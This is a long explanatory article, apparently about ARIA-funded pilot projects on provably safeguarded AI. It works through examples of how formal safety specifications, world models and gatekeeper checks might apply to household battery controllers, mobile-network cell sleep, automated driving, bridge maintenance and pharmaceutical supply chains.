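Five homes raise the voltage to about 251.7 V, which is allowed, and six raise it to about 256.1 V, which isn't. These estimates are slightly too high, because a battery needs less current to deliver the same power at a higher voltage. The exact figures are 250.0 V and 253.7 V, so six homes still exceed the limit.

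If an engineer tests each battery controller alone, the voltage never goes above about 234 V and every controller passes. When the export price then jumps at six o'clock, all six controllers react at the same time, each correctly by the standards of its test. Local voltage measurements help, but they don't prevent every problem. If all six controllers switch off at 253 V and switch on again when the voltage falls, they may do so in unison and make the voltage swing up and down.

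The safety specification therefore has to cover the line as a whole. In the form that ARIA's programme uses, it might read

$$\forall C\in I:\quad \Pr\big(\text{the voltage at some home exceeds } 253\text{ V during the day}\big)\le p$$

where the plausible conditions $I$ include all six homes exporting together. (A real specification would also need a lower limit, for evenings when everyone charges a car.)

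A fixed cap of 4.8 kW per home satisfies this specification if the substation stays at 230 V. If the world model allows the substation to drift between 230 V and 235 V, the safe cap drops to about 3.7 kW. The households then lose more than a fifth of their permitted exports, even on days when the substation is at 230 V. Good controllers could recover some of that loss by responding to conditions, but it is hard to prove that they would still meet the specification.

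### What the SAGEflex team set out to build

SAGEflex ran from February 2025 to May 2026 under Thomas Morstyn, who heads Oxford's Power Systems Architecture Lab (PSAL). His co-investigator was Jakob Foerster, whose laboratory specialises in reinforcement learning. Oxford also lists Yihong Zhou, a postdoctoral researcher, and its research software engineers. It names no network company or aggregator as a partner, although Morstyn said in the university's *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding* that the project aimed to give power system operators enough confidence to adopt safeguarded multi-agent learning.

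PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* cites an estimate from an International Energy Agency initiative that smart flexibility could save $270 billion in network reinforcement worldwide by 2040, because fewer cables and transformers would have to be built. The estimate covers flexibility in general, and other methods of coordination could deliver part of the saving.

The team planned to develop first a curriculum of test problems and then a software platform for training and comparing multi-agent controllers. After that, it would extend the platform to the gatekeeper workflow and tell ARIA's tool builders what grid users needed. The university also promised rigorous safety specifications.

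PSAL lists two key outputs. The first is GradMAP, the method in the 2026 paper by Zhou, Hongtai Zeng and Morstyn. Zhou and Morstyn were both on the SAGEflex team, but Foerster is not an author of the paper. In the second, Zhou and Morstyn used reinforcement learning to adjust processor power limits in an AI data centre so that it could help stabilise the grid's frequency. When a power station fails, the frequency drops, and large users can slow the fall by quickly consuming less. Neither output is a gatekeeper workflow or a formal safety specification.

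GradMAP's simulator could be the physical part of a world model, because it calculates the voltages throughout a network from the power at every home. GradMAP's limits on voltage, stored energy, room temperature and generator output could be turned into a specification. Zhou and colleagues tested it on networks with 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, which is close to what ARIA meant by a curriculum. However, the simulator has no explicit set of plausible conditions, and the limits have no maximum probability of failure.

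### How GradMAP trains 1,000 controllers

In the main test, 1,000 simulated homes share the IEEE 123-bus feeder, a standard model of a medium-voltage local network with 123 connection points. Of these homes, 334 have a battery, 333 a heat pump and 333 a small generator. Each also has solar panels and ordinary, uncontrolled demand.

Each agent is a small neural network with one hidden layer of 16 neurons. Every 15 minutes it receives eight numbers: the time, the state of its device, the home's remaining demand, the import and export prices, the outdoor temperature, the local voltage, and a measure of how urgently the device must reach its required state by the end of the day. It uses these to choose how much power the device should draw or supply. The agents share no parameters and send no messages.

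Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the grid as a black box, so the agent has to work out what to change from the scores of many attempts. Engineers already know the grid's equations, and Zhou and colleagues use them to calculate how a change in one home's power would affect the voltages.

This takes a little care, because voltage appears on both sides of the equation. In the example of the six homes, $V = 230 + 0.2P/V$, where $P$ is their total export in watts. Differentiating both sides and solving for the slope gives

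$$\frac{dV}{dP}=\frac{0.2/V}{1+0.2P/V^2}$$

With five homes exporting, $P$ is 25,000 and $V$ is 250, so each extra kilowatt raises the voltage by about 0.74 V. This technique is called implicit differentiation. On the 123-bus feeder, it uses large matrices instead of single numbers, but the computer doesn't have to retrace every step the power-flow solver took to find the voltages.

Training then proceeds in a loop:

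1. The software simulates a batch of 500 days. Each agent produces a preferred action and a spread around it, then draws its actual action at random from that range, which lets training explore alternatives.
2. A power-flow solver calculates the voltages for every 15-minute step, and the software adds up the costs and the violations.
3. It calculates how each agent's preferred action and spread affect the total score. These slopes are called gradients.
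4. It uses the same gradients for 80 successive updates of the neural networks. A gradient is reliable only near the point where the software calculated it, so a penalty discourages the outputs from moving far from their old values.
5. After ten rounds of steps 1 to 4, the software gives more weight to any kind of violation that is still occurring. It repeats the whole process 20 times.

The score in step 3 is

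$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\text{cost}+\sum_{r=1}^{6}\lambda_r\mathcal{V}_r\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{V}_r$ measures the size of one of six kinds of violation, such as voltages outside the limits or batteries that end the day with too little charge, and $\lambda_r$ is its weight. All the weights can start at zero. The update in step 5 adds a multiple of the average remaining violation to each weight, and since violations can't be negative, a weight never goes down.

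The method is fast because it reuses gradients. The exact alternative, which the researchers call GradMA, calculates new gradients before every update. GradMAP took up to 15 minutes to train the 1,000 agents on one workstation graphics processor, and it reached the same operating cost as GradMA three to five times faster. No frontier model was involved. GradMA is the team's own multi-agent version of existing methods, so the speed-up is measured against a similar method rather than a tool that operators use today.

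### What happened in the tests

Zhou and colleagues trained the agents on 12 months of data, including British household electricity prices that change every half hour, and tested them on the following January. For one day that month, they compared agents trained with a penalty for voltage violations with agents trained without one. Without the penalty, the agents followed prices alone, and the highest voltage reached 1.0862 times nominal, above the limit of 1.05. With the penalty, the highest voltage was 1.0595 times nominal. The worst violation fell by almost three-quarters, from 0.0362 to 0.0095, while the day's cost rose by 6%, from $4,452 to $4,724.

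This is an improvement, but the trained agents still broke the limit on all three phases, the three sets of wires that carry alternating current. Before the researchers added the penalty, one phase peaked at 1.0489, just inside the limit. With the penalty, it reached 1.0550. The total score improved even though that phase no longer complied. A gatekeeper with a strict voltage specification would have rejected these controllers.

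Over all 31 days, GradMAP had the lowest cumulative cost of the methods tested, about 12% less than a naive baseline in which the batteries stay idle, the heat pumps hold a constant temperature and the generators always run at full power. No sensible operator would choose this plan, so the 12% saving shows that the agents learned something useful but is weak evidence of how they compare with good existing practice. GradMAP's violations were "among the lowest", a weaker claim than the one about cost.

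With 1,000 agents, the rival method IPPO, in which each agent learns largely on its own, failed to learn effectively. MAPPO, another rival method, uses every agent's observations during training and needed too much computation to run at this size. Across the three network sizes, GradMAP was up to ten times faster than either method.

GradMAP reduces violations in tests, but Zhou and colleagues do not prove a bound on how often or how badly its agents will break a limit. The current method could not easily yield such a bound, because its training score averages over simulated days, while ARIA's form of guarantee has to hold for each set of conditions separately. Even if all 31 test days had been independent and free of violations, they would have shown, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 9% of similar days contain a violation. The January test also left out the summer afternoons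 when rooftop solar panels raise voltages the most.

Dalrymple argued in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* that "probably safe" is not good enough for a power grid. He presumably meant safety estimated from tests, since his own guarantees also allow a small probability of harm.

GradMAP could still propose controllers for a gatekeeper to check. Its simulator might also help with the checking, because the gradients that show how a battery affects the voltage could guide a search for the patterns of sunshine and demand that cause the worst violations. But failing to find a violation this way would not prove that none exist.

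### SAINTES and advice for control rooms

Much less is public about SAINTES. The University of Exeter advertised for two postdoctoral researchers, with funding from ARIA, to work on "safe and scalable AI decision support tools for energy systems". They were to start on 27 January 2025 and work for 15 months under Dawei Qiu and Zhong Fan, publishing papers and developing open-source tools for simulation and decision-making. The advert doesn't mention SAINTES by name, but the university, funder and subject match those of the project.

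The advert also doesn't specify which decisions the tools would support or how they would handle uncertainty. No paper or software can yet be confidently linked to the project. SAINTES is therefore evidence that ARIA was interested in advice for operators, but not yet that the approach works.

A guarantee has to cover different things when software advises grid operators. Suppose a power line can safely carry 100 MW, and the forecast flow is 92 MW with a typical error of 6 MW. If the errors follow a bell curve, the risk of an overload is about 9%. The software might advise the control room to turn down a wind farm to reduce the flow by 10 MW, which would cut the risk to about 0.1%. If the engineers know only that the central forecast should lie between 92 MW and 96 MW, the same protection requires a reduction of 14 MW. The tool has to show which assumption it is using, because someone must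 pay for the extra 4 MW reduction.

The operator also has to act on the advice, and may reject good advice, accept bad advice out of habit, or act too late. A proof about the recommended action doesn't cover these errors unless the world model includes the operator's possible responses, which are harder to model than power lines. However, an experienced engineer may notice a fault that the software hasn't detected.

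LF Energy, a foundation that supports open-source software for the energy industry, says operators can't rely on AI advice because existing tools tend to react to events instead of anticipating them, their recommendations are often opaque, and research software rarely fits into control-room systems. It also says researchers have paid too little attention to operators' trust. A certificate might help with trust, but it would not connect a prototype to a control room's data, and a certificate that only a mathematician can interpret might make the advice more opaque.

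There is still demand for such tools. The National Energy System Operator, which runs Britain's electricity system, plans to prototype one called Volta for its control room, according to its *AI First design discovery and prototyping*. In the UK government's *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system*, ministers ask what prevents useful AI from being adopted and where standards or clearer regulation are needed.

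### The conventional methods to beat

The main conventional method is optimal power flow. A computer chooses the power of each generator or device so as to minimise cost, subject to the network's equations and limits:

$$\min_P\ \text{cost}(P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V=\Phi(V,P)\quad\text{and}\quad V_{\min}\le V\le V_{\max}$$

The function $\Phi$ stands for the power-flow equations, such as the one with $V$ on both sides in the six-home example. A plan must meet the voltage limits, however profitable it would be to break them. Engineers can check any plan the solver finds by substituting it into the equations. For the six homes, the solver would allow a total export of about 29 kW when the substation is at 230 V, and it could divide this unequally if one household needed to export more.

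Model predictive control extends the idea over time. For instance, the controller forecasts and plans the whole next day but carries out only the first 15 minutes, then measures what happened and plans again. Frequent replanning corrects many errors before they grow. Control theorists can also prove that a safe plan will always exist if the end of each plan meets suitable conditions and the forecast errors stay within known bounds.

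These methods therefore start with an advantage in safety, so the case for learned controllers has to rest on speed, scale or ease of maintenance. Zhou, Wu and colleagues write in *Pre-Trained Actor-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization* that conventional solvers for AC networks are computationally demanding, while reinforcement learning tends to produce plans that violate the constraints. Mylonas and colleagues add that engineers must keep updating a conventional model as the local network changes. This is a fair complaint, although a proof about a learned controller would need an up-to-date model too.

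ARIA had asked for domains with an existing method to serve as a baseline. Grids have two excellent ones, but Zhou and colleagues compare GradMAP with neither, which makes its 12% saving hard to judge. GradMAP would be remarkably good if a central optimiser with perfect forecasts could save only 13%, but if it could save 40%, working without communication would sacrifice most of the possible saving. A central optimiser may be impractical for millions of homes, but Zhou and colleagues could probably have run one on the 10-agent network for comparison.

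The natural baseline for SAINTES would be a control-room engineer using today's software. A trial could present the same simulated evenings to engineers with and without SAINTES's advice, then compare costs, overloads and decision times.

A project described on the University of Oxford's *Martin Doff-Sotta* page uses AI to forecast demand and a provably safe predictive controller to make decisions. It aims to adapt Chronos, a general forecasting model, to account for the weather and the time. Because the neural network only supplies a forecast, the safety proof doesn't need to cover how the network works, but it does need a reliable bound on the forecast's errors.

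### Controllers with built-in protection

SAGEflex entered an active research field. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) documents applications of safe reinforcement learning to voltage control, car charging, electricity markets, restoring power after a blackout and several other tasks. Many of the methods it covers add protection around the learned controller instead of relying on training alone.

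Mylonas and colleagues use a safety layer with a model trained to predict voltages from the agents' observations and proposed actions. If the predicted voltages are outside the limits, the layer makes the smallest change to the actions that brings them back inside. For example, if six homes each proposed to export 5 kW and the predicted voltages were too high, each home would have to export slightly less. The layer needs no map of the network, so a group of households could use it without involving the network company.

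The protection depends on how accurate the prediction is. If the layer underestimates voltage rises by 5%, it will approve a plan predicted to raise the voltage by 23 V, but the true rise will be about 24.2 V, putting the homes at 254.2 V. Engineers could leave a margin for this, but proving the margin large enough would require a bound on the prediction error in every relevant condition, including combinations of actions that never occurred in the training data. The layer also has to consider all the agents' actions together, which brings back some of the communication that GradMAP avoids.

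Another kind of filter uses a control barrier function, which *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) lists as a safety mechanism. The function measures the margin before a safety limit, and the filter restricts how quickly that margin may shrink. For the six homes, the margin could be $h = 253 - V$, and each step could be allowed to reduce it by at most half. At 249 V, $h$ is 4, so the filter blocks any action that would take the voltage above 251 V. As long as an acceptable action always exists and the model predicts its effect correctly, the voltage never exceeds 253 V. Proving that an acceptable action always exists is usually the difficult part, because a passing cloud or a neighbour switching off an oven can change the voltage.

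Other researchers have tried to build assurance into the neural network or its training, and Zhou and colleagues cite two recent examples. Chen and Qin (2025) offer what they call generalisation guarantees for neural dispatch. Such guarantees typically bound how much worse a trained system will perform on new data from the same source, so they may not cover an unprecedented heatwave. Chen, Knueven and Jones (2026) impose hard constraints on a network that converts the solution of a simplified power-flow problem into a solution of the full AC equations. This can prevent the network from proposing a forbidden plan, but it applies to a central calculation rather than to 1,000 agents that each see only their own home.

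The closest match to ARIA's idea of a guarantee may be in the SAGEflex researchers' earlier work. In 2025, Zhou and Morstyn published a paper with Chaimaa Essayeh on the range of power that a group of devices can offer, with a "distributionally robust joint probabilistic guarantee". This guarantee limits the chance that any of several constraints fails, for every probability distribution in a stated family. That is very close to ARIA's requirement that a bound hold for every plausible set of conditions. However, the guarantee applies to aggregating devices, and nobody on the team has yet shown how to obtain the same assurance for GradMAP's neural controllers.

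## Mobile networks, automated driving and ageing structures

Mobile networks have a coordination problem like that of the six homes on one line. An operator can switch off part of a mast at night because nearby equipment will carry its traffic, but it can't switch off all of that equipment too. Net AI, a company that grew out of research at the University of Edinburgh, worked on this problem with ARIA's backing. Other teams in the programme worked on self-driving cars and old bridges, where it is harder to write down everything that can happen.

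### How a cell goes to sleep

A cell is the area that one radio transmitter covers, and in busy places several cells overlap to provide more capacity. The masts and cells that connect phones form the radio access network (RAN). The University of Edinburgh's Bayes Centre, where Net AI has office space, says the RAN accounts for 70 to 80% of a mobile network's energy use.

A radio draws a lot of power even when nobody is using it, so operators put some cells to sleep when demand is low. *RAN-JEPA* (2026) describes the procedure on a test base station with four cells. One cell always stays awake to preserve coverage. Before another cell goes to sleep, the base station hands that cell's phones over to active cells, as it does when phones move out of range. The sleeping cell keeps broadcasting a basic signal that helps phones find the network. When demand rises, the base station restores the cell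 to full operation before sending any traffic through it.

Mobile networks usually start saving energy when traffic falls below a threshold. Eureka, an international network that supports research projects, says engineers who set these rules by hand find it hard to decide which energy-saving feature should start at what time and load. These rules are the baseline for an AI controller. With a good traffic forecast, the controller could put a cell to sleep earlier in the evening and wake it before the morning rush begins.

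### Limiting the risk of overload

Suppose that each of the four cells serves 20 phones and could serve 100 at an acceptable speed. With three cells asleep, the fourth can serve all 80 phones. If a delayed train then brings 30 passengers with phones, everyone's connection slows down until another cell wakes up. Handing a phone over to another cell can also drop a call, and two controllers may each put a cell to sleep because the other's cell was awake. *Demo* (2026) presents energy-saving software from the BeGREEN project. A separate program manages the handovers and has a mechanism for avoiding conflicts.

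An operator could limit these risks with a specification for the whole group of cells. The specification would have to define an overload, for instance as any minute in which some phone in the area gets less than a set speed. It could then cap the probability of an overload at 1 in 1,000 for each hour of cell sleep, under every pattern of demand the world model allows. *A Practical AI-Driven Strategy for Cell On/Off Switching under Adaptable QoS Constraints* (2026) treats limits on service quality as adjustable, which makes sense because operators will disagree about how strict to be.

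Now suppose that one cell uses 800 W awake and 100 W asleep. Six hours of sleep save

$$(800-100)\text{ W}\times 6\text{ h}=4.2\text{ kWh}$$

This is about 22% of the 19.2 kWh that the cell would use if it stayed awake all day. The probability of at least one overload during the six hours is at most the sum of the hourly probabilities:

$$\Pr(\text{overload during the night})\le 6\times 0.001=0.6\%$$

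The bound holds even if overloads tend to happen together, because the sum can overestimate the chance of at least one overload but never underestimate it. Over a year, the same cap would allow an average of up to 2.2 nights with an overload, in return for saving about 1,530 kWh. An operator might accept that if the overloads only slowed video, but emergency calls would need a separate, much stricter limit.

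Cells are unusually suitable for a gatekeeper because there is a simple backup controller, which wakes every cell. But if a cell needs a minute to wake up, the proof must show that the cells already awake can handle the traffic for that minute.

### Forecasts that err on the high side

Net AI's forecasting engine predicts traffic for thousands of antennas with a single model. The company deliberately biases it against underestimating demand, because poor service drives customers away. One common way to create such a bias is to penalise the two kinds of error unequally during training. If $y$ is the actual number of phones and $q$ is the forecast, the penalty might be

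$$\text{penalty}=\begin{cases}999\,(y-q) & \text{if } y>q\\ q-y & \text{if } y\le q\end{cases}$$

Raising the forecast by one phone adds 1 to the penalty for each hour when the forecast was already high enough, and subtracts 999 for each hour when it was too low. The two effects cancel out when the forecast is too low in 1 hour out of 1,000.

A controller that lets a cell sleep only when its neighbours could carry this higher forecast may meet the cap of 1 in 1,000 only on average. The training averages over all the hours in the data, so the forecast could still be too low on every concert night, just as the battery controller could fail in every windless week. Data at such extremes is also scarce, because a year of one antenna's records (8,760 hours) would contain only about nine hours in which demand exceeded the correct forecast.

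### Testing sleep decisions

With ARIA's support, Net AI built synthetic network datasets and realistic test environments so that people could evaluate energy-saving decisions before applying them to live networks. ARIA wanted its pilot teams to produce datasets and simulators of this sort. They also address a wider shortage, as *AI/ML for Mobile Networks* (2026) reports that no high-quality common dataset exists for evaluating AI in mobile networks. The standards body 3GPP specifies the settings for constructing datasets but doesn't supply a standard one, so researchers may follow the same rules and still test on different data.

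Rare conditions are a particular problem for synthetic data, because a generator trained on ordinary conditions may not produce realistic data for an emergency. *Conditional What-If Generation for Radio Access Network Energy* (2026) notes that most data-driven models of RAN energy use only make predictions, and proposes a generative model to explore what would happen in rare and unseen conditions.

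*SLA-Safe Energy Control for AI-Native NG-RAN Using Stability-Aware Constrained PPO* (2026) tests its controller on conditions kept out of training. In a simulation of seven cells, the controller sets each cell to active, light sleep or deep sleep every second. Training covers normal traffic, with 10 to 25 phones per cell, and busy traffic, with 35 to 60. The tests then use bursts of traffic that differ from the training bursts in strength, length or location.

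This is a much better test than replaying familiar traffic, but it is still a sample. Supporting a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 hours with 95% confidence would take 3,000 simulated hours without a failure, or 21,600 episodes of 500 seconds each.

*RAN-JEPA* uses a digital twin, a simulator calibrated to match real equipment, to compare an episode in which a cell sleeps with a matching one in which it stays awake. This isolates the effect of the decision, much like the do-nothing comparison in Dalrymple's example specification. The comparison works better on a mobile network than on a power grid because keeping every cell awake is the cautious choice. But *RAN-JEPA* relies on a learned world model, which people can't audit line by line as they could explicit equations.

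Software can also check an AI system's proposals in simulation just before they take effect. In a design from NVIDIA, an AI planner proposes which cells should sleep, and a simulator predicts the effect on each cell's load and service quality. This resembles a gatekeeper, but it relies on a good simulation result instead of a proof certificate. The Bayes Centre's account of Net AI likewise describes test environments but mentions no formal specification or proof.

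### How much energy the AI saves

Net AI's tools typically cut RAN energy use by 10 to 35%, and by up to 60% at individual antennas in quiet areas, according to the Bayes Centre. VMware, whose platform ran Net AI's software at an industry demonstration, reported a 50% saving there. BeGREEN's software saved up to 40% on an emulated network without reducing service quality. Savings on live networks can be much lower. The Norwegian operator Telenor saved 4% by powering down components at quiet times, according to *AI Standards for Global Impact*, a report by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

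These figures are hard to compare because the baselines differ. For example, *Towards AI-Native RAN* (2025) reports a large field trial by China Mobile in which one AI method saved 26.6% of energy and another saved 34.16%, compared with a network that had no energy-saving features. But China Mobile already uses more than 20 such features, and conventional methods alone would have saved about 21.3%. The AI methods added 5.32 and 12.88 percentage points, or about 7% and 16% of the energy the network would have used under conventional methods.

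A 7% saving can still be worth a lot to a large operator. It is more awkward for ARIA that operators seem willing to try AI for this task without a mathematical guarantee. GSMA's *Ericsson*, an account of the equipment maker's work with Vodafone UK, describes a trial in which AI cut the energy use of 5G radios by up to 70% in quiet hours by putting them into deep sleep. The publicly supported ARIANE II project, whose partners included BT, spent nine months of 2025 moving network energy saving from simulation towards commercial use, according to UKTIN's *ARIANE II Project Closure Report* (2026). A guarantee might still let operators use more aggressive sleep schedules.

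### Why beamforming is a different problem

In the 2024 call for applications, Dalrymple had suggested saving energy another way, by allocating beamforming subchannels in real time. The controller would decide which phone gets each subchannel, which is a slice of the available radio frequencies.

These decisions are far more frequent. A common 5G setting divides time into slots of half a millisecond, or 7.2 million slots an hour. Keeping the sum of the slots' risks below 1 in 1,000 over an hour would limit each slot to a risk of about 1 in 7 billion. There are about 69 billion ways to share 12 subchannels among 8 phones. Searching for a new proof in each slot would take too long, so a verifier would need a proof about the allocation rule that covered every slot in advance.

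Cell sleep is much slower. One of China Mobile's methods, for example, uses data from every 15 minutes, which would leave time to check individual decisions. The world model is the difficult part, because a sleep controller has to allow for what thousands of people will do, whereas beamforming depends mainly on how radio waves travel and interfere. Sleep also saves power that the radio would use while idle, most of which more careful beamforming would not save.

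### A frontier model in the car

York's SAFER-ADS project asked how a carmaker could safely use a frontier model in a complete automated driving system. Carmakers have reason to try because, according to Ullrich, Graichen and colleagues (2025), AI can outperform classical approaches to automated driving and handle greater complexity.

Machine learning is often used for a narrow task in these systems, such as classifying objects in a camera image. The University of York planned to use simulations of real situations to study how giving AI broader functions affects safety assurance. Its announcement doesn't tie the project to a particular function, but a frontier model might, for example, interpret a whole street scene or choose a car's path. A tester can compare a classifier's answers with labelled pictures. Scoring a decision to slow down for a child on the pavement is much harder, because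 several responses may be reasonable and the best one depends on what the child does next.

The university illustrates the danger with a 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle in self-driving mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg. The software had misclassified her and her path, and by the time it predicted a collision, it was too late for automatic avoidance. A small error in perception can therefore become fatal by affecting prediction and braking.

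A larger model may also take longer to respond. A car that travels at speed $v$, brakes after a delay $t$ and slows at a rate $a$ needs a stopping distance of

$$d=vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 30 mph, $v$ is 13.4 metres per second. With a delay of half a second and braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car stops in about 19.5 metres. If a larger model needs one more second to interpret the scene, the distance grows to about 33 metres. Engineers could prove that the car will stop for any stationary pedestrian it detects at least 33 metres away, provided the road and brakes behave as modelled. They would still need tests to measure how often the camera detects someone at that distance in the rain.

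York planned to combine SAFER-ADS with ULTIMATE, Radu Calinescu's other project in the programme. ULTIMATE models the two kinds of uncertainty in a gatekeeper's world model, known probabilities and open possibilities. An invented example shows why a car needs both. Suppose that at 33 metres the camera misses at most 3% of pedestrians and the radar at most 5%. If their errors are independent, at most 0.15% of pedestrians will be missed by both. But heavy rain might affect both sensors. If nobody knows how their errors are related, the proof can assume only that at most 3% will be missed by both, 20 times as many.

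### How a safety case differs from a proof

Alongside the simulations, the York team planned a safety case that would be compatible with existing automotive standards and regulation. A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. Engineers break the main claim into smaller claims until they can give evidence for each. If the main claim is that a car is acceptably safe on city streets at up to 30 mph, the supporting claims might include:

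- the team has found the important hazards, with accident records and expert reviews as evidence;
- the car stops for any stationary pedestrian it detects at 33 metres, with a formal proof as evidence;
- the car almost always detects pedestrians at that distance, with test results as evidence;
- the test conditions resemble real streets, with recordings of ordinary journeys as evidence.

A small program can check the formal proof, but a regulator has to judge whether the test conditions resemble real streets, and may reasonably change its mind after an unforeseen accident. A safety case is useful because it can include things that a proof has to assume, such as the accuracy of the world model and the choice of specification.

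The approaches work well together because a proof certificate can support one claim in a larger safety case. But the proved figure applies to the real car only if the surrounding claims are true. Simon Burton of York described the challenge as defining and demonstrating "safe enough" for complex AI, and that definition can't come from a proof.

Research elsewhere could supply some of the missing evidence. The University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) describes a standardised way to test the datasets behind self-driving vehicles, developed by the university and the AI company Wayve. The framework starts from the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a vehicle is supposed to drive. If that domain includes snowy nights and the dataset contains hardly any, the gap weakens any claim about safety in snow. Filling the gap would strengthen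 the safety case, but it would not prove a limit on the number of crashes.

York's April 2025 announcement came near the start of SAFER-ADS, so it sets out aims but contains no test results, finished safety case or proof.

### Deciding when to repair a bridge

Bridge owners have to decide which structures to inspect, which to repair and which can safely wait. Mind Foundry and the engineering firm WSP wanted AI agents to help with these decisions. Their project, Digital Custodians, takes its name from an older way of working, in which an asset manager would spend a whole career looking after a small number of structures, as the trade publication Megaproject explains. Over about the past 20 years, many of these managers have retired and owners have come to rely on consultants, who know less about each structure's history.

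Mind Foundry wanted the agents to collect data from old and new inspections, including sensor readings, photographs and written reports. The agents would compare each structure with similar ones, forecast how it will deteriorate and plan maintenance across thousands of structures. Human experts would moderate the schedule. The company also promised ARIA a curriculum of high-stakes uses for which the programme could develop safeguards.

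A guarantee might cover how long a rusting steel beam will stay safe. In an invented example, rust has removed 8% of the beam's thickness, and engineers consider the beam unsafe at 20%. If similar beams lose between 0.5 and 2 percentage points a year, the beam will reach the limit in 6 to 24 years. If the measurement could also be wrong by 2 points, the beam may already have lost 10%, and the shortest time falls to 5 years. A gatekeeper would therefore reject a plan to leave the beam alone for six years, even though the beam would probably last much longer. Measuring the beam more accurately might be cheaper than repairing it early.

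This model covers only gradual rust. A flood can wash away the riverbed around a bridge's foundations overnight, and a proof about rust would not put an upper limit on that risk. The world model would also have to include flooding, overloaded lorries and poorly recorded earlier repairs.

The size of the portfolio also affects the specification. A limit of 1 in 10,000 on each structure's yearly probability of collapse would allow an average of ten collapses a year across the UK's 100,000 road and rail structures. If the public would accept no more than one collapse in ten years, the average limit would have to be 1 in a million.

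### Too few failures to learn from

Serious failures are rare, which makes a maintenance tool hard to validate. To show with 95% confidence that the yearly probability of collapse is below 1 in 100,000, an evaluator would need about 300,000 bridge-years without a collapse. That is three years of records for every structure in the country, or 600 years for a trial on 500 bridges. Even these figures assume that bridges fail independently and at a constant rate, but a single flood can damage many bridges at once.

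Old records are also misleading because engineers repair the structures that worry them most. The data may show that badly cracked bridges seldom collapse, but only because someone fixed them in time. An AI system trained on the records without accounting for repairs could treat cracks as harmless. The stock has also aged to an average of over 50 years, a stage at which Mind Foundry says deterioration speeds up, so data from younger bridges may make the coming decades look too safe.

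Evaluators can get faster feedback by asking the system to predict the condition inspectors will record at their next visit. A portfolio of 5,000 structures might provide thousands of comparisons between predictions and inspection records within a few years. These would test forecasts of ordinary deterioration fairly well, but a system could predict rust accurately and still miss the rare fault that makes a bridge collapse.

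Mind Foundry's account of the project gives test figures only for a separate product, Windward Inspect, which records and compares bridge defects. The company says WSP saved 30% of its inspection time and 48% of costs across the life of an asset. These savings are a good reason to collect better inspection data, but they don't show that an AI agent can safely decide which repairs to postpone. The account contains no formal safety specification or proof for such an agent.

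Adoption would also require more than better data. The National Engineering Policy Centre's *Reviving our ageing infrastructure report* (2025) lists seven things that could improve the care of old infrastructure, including data, regulation and skills. A council engineer who postpones a bridge repair on an AI system's advice will want to know who is responsible if the bridge fails.

A guarantee could still be useful if it concerned something inspectors can measure often. For the rusting beam, software could prove that a maintenance schedule keeps the loss below 20% as long as rust removes no more than 2 percentage points a year. Inspectors could then check that assumption on thousands of beams without waiting for one to fail.

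## Supply chains and business processes

People who order medicines rely on forecasts of demand, so a proof that stock won't run out depends on the forecast's assumptions. HASH, a start-up that makes data and simulation software, led ARIA's SAILS project on drug supply chains. Oxford's BPAI project studied AI systems that help to run business processes, such as approving an order or paying a bill. The two projects shared methods, and the three Oxford researchers whom HASH names as its partners (Nobuko Yoshida, David Parker and Adrián Puerto Aubel) were also on the BPAI team.

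### What planners told HASH

HASH's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains* gives the fullest account of SAILS. It draws on more than 100 interviews with over 80 supply chain professionals at more than 40 biopharmaceutical companies. Many of these professionals keep the logic of their decisions in their heads or in spreadsheets. They routinely correct their planning software by hand, such as when its forecasts are consistently wrong for one market or when the COVID years distort them.

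Many interviewees did not want full automation soon and preferred to approve or change an AI system's decisions. When they couldn't see the reasoning behind a recommendation, they often repeated the analysis themselves, so even an accurate tool added to their work. This supports ARIA's view that a lack of assurance keeps AI out of such work. But HASH also found obstacles that a proof certificate would not remove. Some factory machines store their data only locally, some suppliers won't share theirs, and some companies are too busy replacing their main software to try anything else.

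HASH described six applications in detail:

| Application | What the AI system would decide | Example of a safety condition |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature management | Whether to reroute or pause a shipment that is getting too warm | Never deliver a batch that has failed or still needs assessment |
| Scaling up manufacturing | How to adjust a recipe for larger equipment | Stay within limits on temperature, pressure and mixing speed |
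| Supplier management | Whether to audit a supplier or move orders elsewhere | Don't interrupt critical supplies by switching |
| Production planning | Which production rates and lead times a plan should assume | Respect limits on staff and machine running time |
| Long-range capacity | Which sites to open, expand or close over 5 to 10 years | Avoid a significant shortfall in critical products |
| Disruption response | Whether to speed up, reallocate or produce stock | Use approved routes and don't harm some patient groups disproportionately |

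Some of the conditions would need rewriting before anyone could prove them. HASH wants the temperature system to "always correctly detect and respond to temperature excursions", which is impossible if a sensor can break. A provable version would limit the probability of missing an excursion, given an assumed rate of sensor failure. Another condition forbids any action that increases the risk of an excursion. Read literally, it would keep a batch in a parked lorry even when a slightly riskier route could get it to a hospital about to run out. HASH's chief executive, Dei Vilkinsons, says in a later post on a notebook about the programme, hosted by the research lab Ink & Switch, that such prohibitions would hold only up to a stated probability. This makes them provable in principle, although someone still has to choose the probability.

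HASH expects companies to adopt the technology in six steps. They would first combine their data, then document their decisions, build monitoring tools and add forecasts. An AI system would not recommend actions until the fifth step or act by itself until the sixth. The early steps may well be worth paying for, but a company that stopped there would never use a gatekeeper.

The evidence about SAILS comes almost entirely from HASH and ARIA. ARIA says the team has "identified and validated the most promising applications", but HASH's own report lists validation as a task for 2026, through pilots with multinational companies. HASH's chief technology officer, Ciaran Morinan, said in an interview that the pilots were under way by June 2026 (ARIA's *HASH*, 2026), but neither he nor Vilkinsons named any partners or gave results. HASH's largest figures describe the size of the problem rather than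 any saving, such as the consultancy IQVIA's estimate that temperature excursions cost the pharmaceutical industry more than $35 billion a year.

### How a supply chain becomes a world model

In another post on the Ink & Switch notebook, HASH models a company that delivers liquid nitrogen by road. The model uses a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places. A token can stand for a unit of stock, an order or a lorry. Events such as deliveries, called transitions, remove tokens from some places and add them to others.

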